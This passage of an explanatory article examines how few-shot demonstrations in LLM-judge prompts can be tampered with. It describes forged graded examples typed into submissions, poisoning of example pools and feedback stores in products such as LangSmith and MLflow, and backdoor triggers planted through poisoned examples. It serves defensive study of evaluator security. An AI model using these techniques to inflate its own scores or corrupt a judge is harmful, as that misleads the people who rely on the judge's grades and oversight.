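# Security of the few-shot examples used to calibrate LLM judges

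## What is an LLM judge, and why are graded examples put in its prompt?

An LLM judge is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives) that scores, labels or ranks other texts. Teachers and researchers use LLM judges to grade students' answers. AI developers use them to compare chatbots, filter search results and produce ratings for training newer models. Human grading is still the standard for most of these tasks, but it is slow and expensive.

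Operators, the people who set up and run a judge, often put a few graded examples, called demonstrations, in its prompt. Each demonstration contains an input, its score and sometimes a reason for the score. Demonstrations are meant to bring the judge's scores closer to a human standard. This makes them a security concern, because someone who can alter them, or pass off forged ones as real, may be able to move the scores away from that standard.

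Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judge as a function. In slightly simplified notation:

result = J(X, C)

X is the submission, the text being judged, which usually comes from someone with an interest in its score. C is the evaluation context: the instructions, the rubric (the written criteria for scoring) and the demonstrations. J is the model. If X holds one text, the judge gives it a score or a label. If X holds two, it picks the better one, a common way to compare chatbots. With three or more, it can rank them. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, treat the form of the output as a separate choice from the number of texts, so a judge given ten candidates may score each one, rank them or pick only the best.

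For a given model and submission, only C can change the result, apart from random variation between runs. Even the order of the texts can affect it. Li and colleagues describe a standard precaution for comparisons, which is to run the judge twice, swapping the two candidates, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

### A sample prompt

The invented prompt below asks a judge to grade a school science answer from 0 to 3.

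| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| A. Instructions | Grade the student's answer from 0 to 3. Question: a metal spoon and a wooden spoon have lain in the same room all night. Why does the metal one feel colder? |
| B. Rubric | One point for each idea: (1) both spoons have the same temperature; (2) metal conducts heat better than wood; (3) heat therefore leaves the hand faster. |
| C1. Demonstration | Answer: "Both are at room temperature, but metal is a better conductor, so it takes heat from your hand faster." Score: 3. Reason: all three ideas. |
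| C2. Demonstration | Answer: "Metal conducts better so it sucks the warmth out of your hand." Score: 2. Reason: ideas 2 and 3, in everyday words; nothing about equal temperature. |
| C3. Demonstration | Answer: "Metal is just a colder material than wood." Score: 0. Reason: contradicts idea 1 and lacks the other two. |
| D. Submission | Answer: "They're the same temperature really. The metal one just pulls the heat out of you quicker." Score: |

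The operator supplies parts A to C, which make up the context, and the student supplies part D. Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same order (instructions, rubric, demonstrations, submission) for their experiments in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*.

The demonstrations settle some questions that the rubric leaves open. Part B doesn't specify whether slang is acceptable, but C2 shows that it is. The answer in part D clearly earns the points for ideas 1 and 3, but even with the demonstrations, it is unclear whether "pulls the heat out of you quicker" also counts as saying that metal conducts better. A strict teacher would give 2 and a generous one 3. A fourth demonstration could push the judge toward either score without any change to the rubric.

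### Learning from the prompt alone

In-context learning is a model's picking up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the internal numbers that training has set. The model does not study C1 to C3 and remember them for the next student. It processes them afresh each time, as part of the text that it has to continue. Chu and colleagues write the choice of a score as

ŷ = argmax P(y | x, I, R, E)

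where x is the submission, I the instructions, R the rubric and E the set of demonstrations. The model assigns a probability to each possible score y in the light of everything to the right of the bar, and the most probable score becomes the grade. Change E and the probabilities may change, though the model is the same.

A zero-shot prompt has no examples, a few-shot prompt has a handful, and a many-shot prompt has dozens or hundreds. Many-shot prompts became practical once models could take in very long texts. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built prompts with as many as 512 examples, or about 200,000 characters for a single grading.

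### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibrating" a judge means bringing its scores into line with a human standard, here by showing it demonstrations. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers started with 97 short stories that people had rated and set aside a fifth of them as an example pool, the stored collection from which demonstrations come. They chose representative demonstrations from it by grouping stories with similar ratings. Before using the judge, they checked its scores against the ratings of the remaining stories.

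Statisticians also use "calibrated" to describe probabilities. A model is well calibrated in their sense if about 70 per cent of the answers to which it assigns a 70 per cent probability are right. A judge that puts 60 per cent on every score it chooses meets this standard if it matches the teacher's score 60 times in 100, even though its grades are poor. If it matched the teacher 95 times in 100, its grades would be good but its probabilities would be too low. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) therefore measures probabilistic calibration separately from accuracy.

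Researchers can also correct a judge without changing its prompt. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025), van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues used up to 100 texts labelled by both humans and the judge to fit a linear mapping from the judge's labels to the human ones, then applied it to the judge's answers. In practice this amounts to a lookup table that replaces each of the judge's labels with the human label that most often went with it. On one medical task, the models kept answering "non-serious" where a nurse had written "not medical", so the table replaced the first label with the second.

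### Do demonstrations bring scores closer to human ones?

On average, putting graded examples in a judge's prompt hardly improves its agreement with humans. Van den Burg and colleagues tested three models of the time (Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B) on 29 judging tasks, such as rating summaries, translations and chains of reasoning. They compared a prompt with no examples (zero-shot) to one with an example for each possible label, using only cases on which the human raters had agreed. With the examples, average agreement with humans rose by 0.8 percentage points for Claude and 1.14 for Mixtral, and fell by 1.4 for Llama. Claude's gain depends on a single task, rating the fluency of summaries, where agreement rose from 4.5 to 35.6 per cent. Without that task, Claude's agreement falls by about 0.3 points on average.

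Some of the individual changes behind these averages were very large. With examples in the prompt, Mixtral's agreement with humans on the coherence of one set of explanations rose from 39 to 86 per cent, but its agreement on the factual consistency of summaries fell from 69 to 12 per cent. The examples affected the scores but did not reliably bring them closer to the human ones. Van den Burg and colleagues suspect that the longer prompts made the instructions harder to follow.

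Their lookup table did much better, improving on the zero-shot judges by a relative average of 142 per cent. That figure overstates the benefit, because a task that starts near zero can improve by a thousand per cent or more, and two such tasks account for nearly nine tenths of Claude's average. Still, unlike the demonstrations, the table helped on most tasks.

Results are similar for newer models. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) ran 18 judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. For each item, they took three human labels, replaced one at random with the judge's label, and measured agreement before and after. A judge passed if the data showed that the swap increased disagreement by less than a tenth. Zero-shot judges passed in 37.3 per cent of 201 pairings of judge and dataset, and few-shot judges in 35.3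 per cent, a difference of four pairings. Adding more examples sometimes helped, but there was no steady trend.

The effect again depended on the model and the task. With few-shot prompting, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 80 per cent of datasets, up from 65 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Luna dropped from 41 per cent to 29 per cent. On the Loneliness dataset, examples brought all eleven text judges closer to the human labels. GPT-5.6 Terra's panel agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.32 to 0.59. The human panel's agreement was 0.90, so every judge still failed. On SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, all five commercial judges got slightly worse.

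In at least one study, the examples seem to change how strict a judge is. For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) had experts label chatbot answers as consistent or inconsistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, then asked four models to reproduce the labels for 3,356 answers. Adding two acceptable and two unacceptable examples to the prompt made little difference to three of the judges. GPT-4o-mini's weighted F1, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect judge, rose from 0.890 to 0.898. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about as much, and Grok 4.1 Fast lost a little.

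The fourth judge, the Qatari model Fanar, had been very lenient. With the examples, it caught 45 per cent of the violations instead of 26, and its F1 rose from 0.816 to 0.862, though its safety filter blocked it from judging about a third of the answers. Raad and colleagues also tested the judges on 711 borderline answers that the experts had called partly aligned. On these, the same four examples made Fanar stricter, cutting the share it accepted from 91 to 76 per cent, but made Grok more lenient, raising its share from 53 to 59 per cent.

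Adding more examples does not reliably improve a judge. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, up to 80 demonstrations gave a GPT-4o-mini judge only marginal gains over its raw scores, on a single random split of the data. Song and colleagues were more positive about many-shot prompts, but they measured the judge's consistency rather than its agreement with people. Their judge, GPT-4o, rated answers to 200 school maths problems from 1 to 10, using examples with model-written ratings and reasons. As the number of examples grew, two runs of the judge agreed with each other more often. This is useful, since two zero-shot runs over the full set of problems had disagreed on nearly half the ratings, but a judge can consistently repeat the same mistake. Song and colleagues also compared the quality of the judge's reasons, but they used GPT-4o to make that comparison.

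They also found that extra examples with only questions and answers, and no grades, barely affected consistency, so the effect of graded examples came from the grades.

The strongest evidence for demonstrations comes from choosing them carefully. Chu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade answers from high-school physics, chemistry and a test of how well teachers understand mathematics teaching. Their method, GUIDE, looks for pairs of answers that read almost alike but deserve different scores, and has a model explain why each gets its score rather than the neighbouring one. It then searches for the set of 4 to 16 demonstrations that produces the best grading on a validation set. The table gives the share of test answers that received exactly the human score.

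| Demonstrations in the prompt | Physics | Chemistry | Teacher knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' examples as supplied (none existed for physics) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Most similar to the submission | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| GUIDE | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Many systems choose the graded answers most similar to the one being judged as examples. In chemistry and teacher knowledge, this did worse than using the experts' fixed handful of examples. GUIDE beat both by a wide margin. In chemistry, it also raised quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalizes large errors more than small ones, from 0.39 to 0.59. However, each chemistry task had fewer than 40 test answers, so one answer changes accuracy on that task by almost three percentage points. The results also include no zero-shot baseline for chemistry or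 teacher knowledge, so it is unclear how much the experts' own examples contributed.

Smaller studies report gains that are hard to rely on. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), examples raised a judge's mean alignment with human scores from 0.80 to 0.86, but on only ten held-out samples. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a marking scheme and marking examples. The model's grades exactly matched human grades 86.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.6 per cent between two humans. This agreement is impressive, but the comparison does not show how much the examples contributed.

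Good examples may fail to help a capable model because they lead it to skip its usual reasoning. *MedUPS* (2026) found that, in medical diagnosis, five demonstrations showing only the answer made models worse if they normally reason at length before answering, probably because the models copied the short format. The same may happen to judges, since many grading demonstrations consist of a text and a bare score, but this is a guess.

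Operators therefore have reason to keep using examples, which do improve judging on the right task with the right model, and reason to check each set against human scores that the judge has not seen. Whatever the average gain, examples are a security concern if they can move scores, and the swings in these experiments, most of which occurred with honest examples, leave little doubt that they can.

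### One stream of text

A reader can see that parts A to C of the sample prompt belong to the school and part D to the student, but the model has no such view of who wrote what. In the formal account by Al Masoud and colleagues, it computes its score over the input and the context joined together. The model processes the rubric, the demonstrations and the submission as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and any token can influence the grade.

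Operators can mark which parts of a request are instructions and which are text to be judged. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) separated the rubric from the customer's message and the chatbot's reply in their requests to two GPT models. They labelled the message and the reply as untrusted data and allowed only a whole number from 1 to 5 as output. Raad and colleagues put their instructions in the system message, a part of the request meant for the operator, and the text under judgment in the user message. These habits are reasonable, but a label such as "untrusted" is also text in the model's input, and it works only as far as training has taught the model to respect it. Restricting the output to five numbers prevents stray replies, but the judge can still give a 5 to work that deserved a 2.

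The demonstrations make the boundary harder to maintain because part C has just shown the model that an answer followed by a score and a reason is evidence of how to grade. A student can type the same sequence into part D.

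## Who could tamper with the examples, and at what point?

An attacker can put a bad example in front of a judge in two ways. With forged demonstrations, the attacker writes fake graded examples into a submission, so they appear in part D of the sample prompt. With pool poisoning, the attacker alters or adds examples in the operator's collection, and the operator's system later places them in part C. Anyone allowed to submit something can forge demonstrations, but poisoning the pool requires some influence over the collection, and who has that influence depends on where the examples come from.

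### From a student's answer to the prompt

A teacher may have made up demonstration C2 in the sample prompt, the answer in which metal "sucks the warmth out of your hand". If an operator writes the examples and then leaves them alone, outsiders have no way to change them. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), a study of poisoned documents in question-answering systems, wrote its judge's worked examples into the prompt and froze the whole prompt before scoring its results. Only an insider with permission to edit the prompt could have altered those examples. That insider could change an example's text, score or reason, replace it or reorder the set, and the change would affect every later judgment. They could probably also rewrite the rubric or the final grades, so the main advantage of tampering with the examples is that it is less conspicuous.

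Alternatively, a real student wrote C2 last year and a teaching assistant gave it 2 points. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), the grading prompts for a university bioinformatics course included several student submissions that people had already graded. The models graded more strictly when given only the rubric and too generously when given only the examples, and did best when given both.

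Here the student wrote the demonstration's text without access to the pool, and the teaching assistant gave it a score and a reason. Someone else, or a piece of code, decides which graded answers go into the prompt and in what order. Picking only the most generously graded answers could shift the judge's scores even if every stored grade is defensible.

Operators with no graded work of their own can take it from a published dataset, but the supplier could change anything in the dataset before they download it. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TeachGrade*, built the pool for each of 12 exam tasks from 20 teacher-scored answers in SAS-Bench, a published benchmark. The threat model of He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, fits a dishonest supplier or contributor. Their attacker controls part of a dataset but does not know which model will use it, how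 many examples will go into each prompt or what the test questions are. The attacker changes only the wording of the examples and leaves every label correct (clean-label poisoning), so an operator who rechecked the scores would find nothing wrong. The attack lowered the accuracy of language models used as text classifiers, for instance to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, but the paper did not test it on judges.

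Random sampling limits how often a bad example appears. If a pool holds 100 examples and the system draws five at random for each judgment, one altered example will be in 5 per cent of the prompts. An attacker who alters five examples will get at least one into about 23 per cent of the prompts.

Retrieving examples by similarity weakens this protection. Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, found that retrieved examples gave more accurate grades than random ones, though Chu and colleagues saw no advantage in two of their three subjects. Typically, as in *Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System* (2025), the prompt lists similar past answers with their labels and feedback.

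The system searches for examples that resemble the submission, so the submitter has some control over which ones it finds. A student who knew of an overgenerous example could imitate its wording to bring it into the prompt. Someone who wanted to hurt a rival could plant a harshly graded example that resembles what the rival is likely to write. Both attacks follow from how retrieval works, but none of these grading studies tested them.

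The way a judge retrieves examples can make such attacks harder. TeachGrade first makes a rough judgment of the submission and estimates how complete each step is. It then finds stored cases at a similar level of completion and ranks them by the words they share with the step, the question and the rough judgment. It retrieves at most six cases per step and prefers cases from different source answers, so cases from one altered answer cannot easily fill the list. Yan and colleagues also freeze the pool before scoring, which keeps new submissions out of it, and record the source of each case for later audits.

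Each task has only 20 graded answers, so one bad answer makes up 5% of the pool. A language model also turns the graded answers into general grading rules, which the judge sees with every submission. A bad answer could therefore influence grades even when the system does not retrieve it.

### When software chooses the examples

GUIDE, the method Chu and colleagues used to choose demonstrations, is an automatic prompt optimizer, a program that tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the one that scores best. The model that writes GUIDE's reasons receives each answer with its recorded score. If someone had altered that score, the model would justify the wrong one, and the false example would come with a plausible explanation that no human had written. An attacker could also copy a real answer and move its score by one point, creating the kind of near-identical pair that GUIDE looks for.

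GUIDE's validation set, a separate group of graded answers, offers some protection. An example that made the judge worse in general would probably lower the judge's accuracy on this set and be dropped. An example that affected only rare submissions might be kept, and an attacker who could change the validation scores could make a bad set of examples look like the best one.

Evidence from another task suggests that these scores need at least as much protection as the examples. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) attacked prompt optimizers using HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds if the model complies. Manipulating the feedback given to the optimizer raised the success rate by up to 48 percentage points and did much more damage than injecting malicious queries.

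### Products that save corrections as examples

Some products build the example pool while the judge is in use. One is LangSmith, LangChain's platform for testing and monitoring AI applications. A reviewer who disagrees with a judge's score enters a corrected one and can attach an explanation. According to LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*, the platform saves the correction to a dataset, usually within a minute or two, and inserts it into the judge's later prompts. By default, LangSmith uses five examples, picked at random if the dataset holds more. Users can also edit the stored examples directly. LangChain's *How to audit evaluator scores* explains how to enter corrections by hand or from a program. A stolen access key might therefore be enough to add false ones.

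The reviewer supplies the score and the reason, but the text comes from the run that the judge was evaluating. If that run was a chatbot conversation, a member of the public may have written part of the text. If the text contains forged demonstrations and the reviewer corrects the inflated score without deleting them, LangSmith will store them with the corrected score and may include them in the prompts for other people's submissions. The effect is hard to predict, since the low score could also teach the judge to mark such texts down. *ER-MIA* (2026) studied a related problem in Mem0 and A-mem, which store memories for chatbots. It measured how much the chatbots' answers to questions deteriorated after false memories were injected, but it did not test judges.

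MLflow, an open-source platform for developing AI systems, offers a similar feature called MemAlign. It stores experts' feedback as examples and uses a language model to extract general guidelines from that feedback. According to MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*, MemAlign gives the judge all the guidelines for each new judgment, along with the five most relevant examples by default. One piece of false feedback could therefore produce a guideline that applies to every submission. Operators can delete feedback and whatever MemAlign derived from it, but they have to know which feedback is bad.

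A little feedback can change a judge considerably. Databricks' *MemAlign* reports visible improvements after 2 to 10 examples. At the same company, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues used about 50 labelled examples to align judges of machine-learning notebooks, which cut the error on the three worst criteria by 74 to 89 per cent. These figures come from honest feedback and don't show how much damage the same amount of dishonest feedback would do. The source of false feedback may also be easy to disguise, because in MLflow's *End-to-End Judge Workflow* the program that records a label also marks whether it came from a human.

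Galileo, another evaluation platform, has changed its design in ways that affect the risk of tampering. Galileo's *Continuous Learning via Human Feedback* describes the earlier version, in which a language model turned reviewers' comments into examples and added them to the judge's prompt. Lacey explains in *Your Evals Are Wrong 20% of the Time* that this version kept only the 15 most recent corrections, so anyone who could submit 15 new ones could remove all the other reviewers' corrections without editing any records.

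The replacement, Autotune, has no such limit and rewrites the whole prompt using all the feedback. Administrators can reject corrections, inspect the changes to the prompt and test the new judge before publishing it. Splunk, which offers Autotune in its monitoring product, also keeps earlier versions of each judge so users can go back to them.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker's most obvious aim is to raise their own score, and forged demonstrations suit it well. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *\*\*Important\*\* You should give me full credits!*, imagined a student who submits once, sees only the final score and knows neither the model nor the rubric. The student also doesn't know the question in advance, so the same forged text has to work on any question. The researchers took real student answers, gave them all full marks with approving reasons, and placed 32 of them before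 the answer to be graded. This raised average scores with all five models tested as graders. An operator who uses no demonstrations could also be vulnerable, because the forged ones are inside the submission.

Lowering someone else's score is harder this way. It can work if both texts are in one prompt, as when the judge compares two chatbots, because a win for one is a loss for the other. If the judge scores each text separately, the attacker has to change something that goes into the prompt for scoring the victim's text, such as the example pool.

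Another attacker may only want to make the judge unreliable, perhaps to discredit it. This was the goal in the experiments by He and colleagues, and the attacker does not need to know whose work the judge will see.

The last aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the judge's output only when a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in the input. Poisoned examples might teach a judge to give the top score to any answer containing that phrase. Checking the judge against human scores would reveal little, since ordinary answers don't contain the trigger. Researchers have planted backdoors in judges through their training data, but changing a few examples in a prompt would require far less access.

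| Route | Access needed | How long it lasts | Tested on an LLM judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged demonstrations | Permission to submit | One judgment, unless the system saves the submission as an example | Yes, by Li, Filippov and colleagues |
| Pool poisoning: wording only | Writing work that enters the pool, or control of part of a dataset | Until someone removes the example | He and colleagues tested only text classifiers |
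| Pool poisoning: scores or reasons | A role as annotator, reviewer or dataset supplier, or permission to edit the pool | Until someone removes the example and anything derived from it | No test in the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues |
| Pool poisoning: selection | Influence over the optimizer's feedback or the code that picks examples | Until the operator chooses a new set | Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues tested feedback to prompt optimizers, using harmful requests |
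| Pool poisoning: demonstrations fixed in the prompt | Permission to edit the prompt | Every judgment until someone restores the original | No test in the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues |

Attacks that need more access may also be more effective. Al Masoud and colleagues describe experiments by Maloyan and Namiot in which attacks on a judge's system prompt succeeded 15 percentage points more often, on average, than attacks hidden in submissions. Neither kind of attack involved tampered examples, so the comparison is only suggestive here.

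### A gap in the research

The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues shows that poisoned demonstrations have received little attention. They screened 863 works on the security of LLM judges and selected 45. Their definition of a judge's context includes demonstrations, but their classification of attacks on judges has no category for poisoned ones. The classification covers poisoned training data, altered rubrics, instructions hidden in submissions, and small text changes such as inserted emojis. Forged demonstrations would fit under hidden instructions, but pool poisoning doesn't clearly fit any category.

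One selected work involves poisoned demonstrations, but the attacker uses the judge as a tool. Liu and colleagues wanted to plant backdoors in language models that write programs for robots and visual reasoning systems. They had a judge assess whether the poisoned examples looked like genuine human ones and used its feedback to improve them. The planted defect appeared in more than 90 per cent of attempts with the judge's help and in 20 to 25 per cent without it.

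The survey may have missed relevant studies because it covers publications only up to March 2026 and included preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations.

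## Why do examples in a prompt change the scores a model gives?

A model could grade like a strict teacher or a lenient one where a rubric leaves room for judgment, as it does with the spoon answer in part D, because its training data contains the work of both. According to one influential account, examples change scores because they are evidence about which kind of grader to imitate. Forged examples may also change scores more crudely, by leading the model to grade the wrong text.

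### Inference about a hidden task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model infers the task from the examples in a prompt, using a skill it learned in training. In training, the model has to predict the next word of a document, which is easier once it has worked out what kind of document it is. In a short biography, for instance, a nationality often follows a name. If a prompt lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", the model can infer that it should give a nationality, though the prompt never says so, and continue with "Polish".

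For a judge, the hidden task is the grading standard. With a finite list of possible standards, the account comes to two lines:

P(y | x, E) = Σ_θ P(y | x, θ) · P(θ | E)

P(θ | E) ∝ P(θ) · P(y₁ | x₁, θ) · P(y₂ | x₂, θ) · … · P(yₖ | xₖ, θ)

As before, x is the submission, y a possible score and E the set of k demonstrations, where xᵢ and yᵢ are the text and score of the i-th. θ is one possible standard, and Σ_θ is the sum over all possible standards. The prior, P(θ), is the probability of standard θ given the instructions and rubric but before any examples, and P(θ | E) is its probability after the examples. P(y | x, θ) is the probability that a grader with standard θ would give this submission the score y. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

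In the first line, the model's prediction is an average over possible standards, weighted by how probable each one is. In the second, a standard gains weight when it makes the scores in the demonstrations likely. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) writes the weights as a product in this way. In the original version by Xie and colleagues, the weights depend on the whole prompt, including the submission, so graded examples that a student types into an answer are also evidence about the standard.

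Training builds the rule into the model once, and the model reuses it for every later prompt, so it doesn't carry out this sum explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "amortized" inference.

Xie and colleagues proved that a model's predictions approach the best possible ones as examples accumulate. Their proof covers only text from a simplified statistical source, and it requires each example to add more information about the task than the awkward joins between examples obscure. They also showed that longer examples reduce the error, since the input text carries information as well as the label. This suggests that tampering with an example's answer or reason could change a judge's scores even if the example's own score is left intact.

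### A toy case

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a judge starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the standard is strict rather than lenient, so "lenient" has a probability of 5 per cent. Suppose each over-generous demonstration is three times as likely under the lenient standard as under the strict one, so each one triples the odds of "lenient". The last column assumes that a lenient grader would give the spoon answer in part D a 3 nine times in ten, a strict grader would do so once in ten, and both would otherwise give it a 2.

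| Over-generous examples | Odds, lenient to strict | Probability of "lenient" | Probability of a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% | 21% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% | 36% |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59% | 57% |
| 4 | 81 to 19 | 81% | 75% |
| 5 | 243 to 19 | 93% | 84% |

A judge that outputs the most probable score gives a 2 after one or two bad examples, then switches to a 3 after the third. Someone who watched only the final grades would see no sign of the first two bad examples.

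A genuine strict example cancels one over-generous example if it is three times likelier under the strict standard than under the lenient one. Adding two strict examples to the five over-generous ones in the last row lowers the probability of "lenient" to 59 per cent. Adding four lowers it to 14 per cent, and adding five restores the original 5 per cent. A clearer rubric also helps by raising the prior odds against "lenient", but even if it raised them from 19:1 to 199:1, five over-generous examples would still make "lenient" slightly more likely than not.

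Real models seem to give each additional example less weight than this. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled the odds as

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the prior, N the number of examples, γ the weight of the first one and α the rate at which later ones lose value. In the toy case α is 0. If it were one half, the judge would need nine over-generous examples to reach 59 per cent and 25 to reach 93.

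They tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by showing it up to 128 answers typical of a persona, such as a narcissist, and then asking whether it agreed with various statements. The formula's predictions on held-out data had a 0.98 correlation with the model's actual probabilities. But the formula describes average behaviour and its constants are fitted to the data, so other mechanisms that produce an S-shaped curve might fit about as well. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) supports the averaging idea in more controlled settings, where trained models behaved like a weighted mixture of two strategies. Neither study involved grading.

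### Where the model keeps the task

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a hidden state for every token, which is a long list of numbers that the next layer builds on. If a model infers a task from examples, these hidden states should contain some information about the task.

He et al. tested whether disturbing a model's hidden states would spoil its learning from examples. They gave LLaMA2-7B five labelled film-review sentences and a sixth to classify, then added random noise to the hidden state of the prompt's last token, at 0.1, 0.3 or 1 times the natural spread of the state's values. Accuracy fell, and it fell further when they disturbed every layer than when they disturbed only the layer that earlier work had linked most closely to the task. Their poisoning attack builds on this result by choosing wording that distorts the hidden states. The experiment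 is weak evidence about what the states contain, since noise at the last token would probably disrupt any prediction, with or without examples.

Bigelow and colleagues added a fixed vector, computed from contrasting prompts, to models' hidden states. This shifted the log odds by a roughly constant amount regardless of the number of examples, as if the prior had changed. It worked in only one or a few layers and had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

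*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It traces how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters sort sentences into two classes with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". The hidden state at each label token works like an entry in a lookup table. About twenty attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, write the class of the preceding sentence into that hidden state. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety later heads find the entries with the same class and copy their labels.

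To show this, they built pairs of prompts that differed in one place and copied hidden values from one to the other. When they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class and kept the original label, the odds of the right answer fell by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class changed the odds by only about 8 per cent. They also found that each of the later heads divides a nearly fixed amount of attention among matching examples, which may be one reason each extra example has less effect than the last.

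An example that gives a mediocre answer a 3 should mainly raise the scores of other mediocre answers if the judge looks up similar cases, but it should raise the scores of all answers if the judge infers a general standard. Gao and Gao studied only simple classification, so their circuit doesn't show which of these a judge does.

### Do models use the labels at all?

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that the pairing of text and label often hardly matters, although both accounts assume it does. They tested six language models on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using two methods of getting an answer from each model. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered performance by at most about 5 points, but other changes did more harm. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences lowered it by 3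 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples seemed to work mainly by showing which labels were available, what the inputs looked like and how to lay out an answer.

If judges are like this, a demonstration with a wrong score does little harm as long as the score is on the right scale. But random errors are a poor guide to deliberate ones. In a task with two labels, a random label is right half the time, and the wrong ones don't favour either side. The toy judge would also stay at 19 to 1 if it saw equal numbers of over-strict and over-generous examples. An attacker would make all the errors favour the same side. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, the model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification, though it still did better than with no examples.

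Random labels can also hurt performance. When He and colleagues used them as a comparison for their attack, they described the loss as under 7 points, but their results include much larger losses. On a task with four emotions, Pythia-6.9B fell from 70 to 39 per cent. GPT-4 lost between 3 and 9 points on the five datasets.

Flipping every label is a stronger test, because a model that learns from the pairing should then give the wrong answer most of the time. Jerry Wei and colleagues did this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), using 16 examples per class. Small models barely changed their answers. The larger text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent accuracy to 22.5, far below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, so it was following the flipped examples. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to carry out requests, made models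 more resistant to flipped labels. Flan-PaLM, the tuned version of Google's PaLM, never fell clearly below chance, while PaLM itself fell as low as 31 per cent. On this evidence, a large judge would follow consistently wrong scores, though instruction tuning would offer some protection, and a small judge would mostly ignore them.

Gao and Gao found a likely reason for the effect of size. They separated the part of a model's preference that follows the examples from the part that follows the meaning of the label words. In the Qwen3 family, the two parts were about equal at 0.6 billion parameters, so they cancelled out when the labels were flipped. Both grew with size, but the part that follows the examples grew faster, and at 8 billion parameters the model favoured the flipped label by nearly 3 to 1. In an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, both parts were about two and a half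 times as strong as in the untuned version, and their ratio hardly changed. This fits the resistance seen in Flan-PaLM only loosely, since the tuned Qwen model relied on the examples no less, relative to its prior knowledge, than the untuned one.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that flipped labels matter, including in fairly small models:

- Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels.
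- *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with quite different architectures could also pick up flipped labels, on tasks about understanding a given text.
- Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight flipped examples, and its accuracy on film reviews dropped from above 90 per cent to about 48. One flipped example had cost only 5 to 10 points.

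An accuracy of 48 per cent means that the model neither kept to the usual meaning of the labels nor reliably reversed it. A judge that behaved this way would give scores that look noisy rather than consistently shifted, which would help an attacker who wants to discredit the judge more than one who wants a higher grade.

A model's prior knowledge of the task also seems to matter. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026) tested five models on properties of short protein fragments. Removing the examples lowered their macro-F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.223 on average. Flipping the labels lowered it by 0.432, so wrong examples were worse than none. With GPT-J, wrong examples had been better than none. The hidden-task account would explain the difference if the models had weaker expectations about peptides than about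 everyday language.

A judge probably falls in between. It has strong priors about which answers are good or bad, but few about where a particular teacher draws the line between a 2 and a 3. An attacker only has to move that line by a point, which contradicts much less of what the model has learned than reversing the scale would, so resistance to flipped labels may be little protection against inflated scores.

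### When every example has the same score

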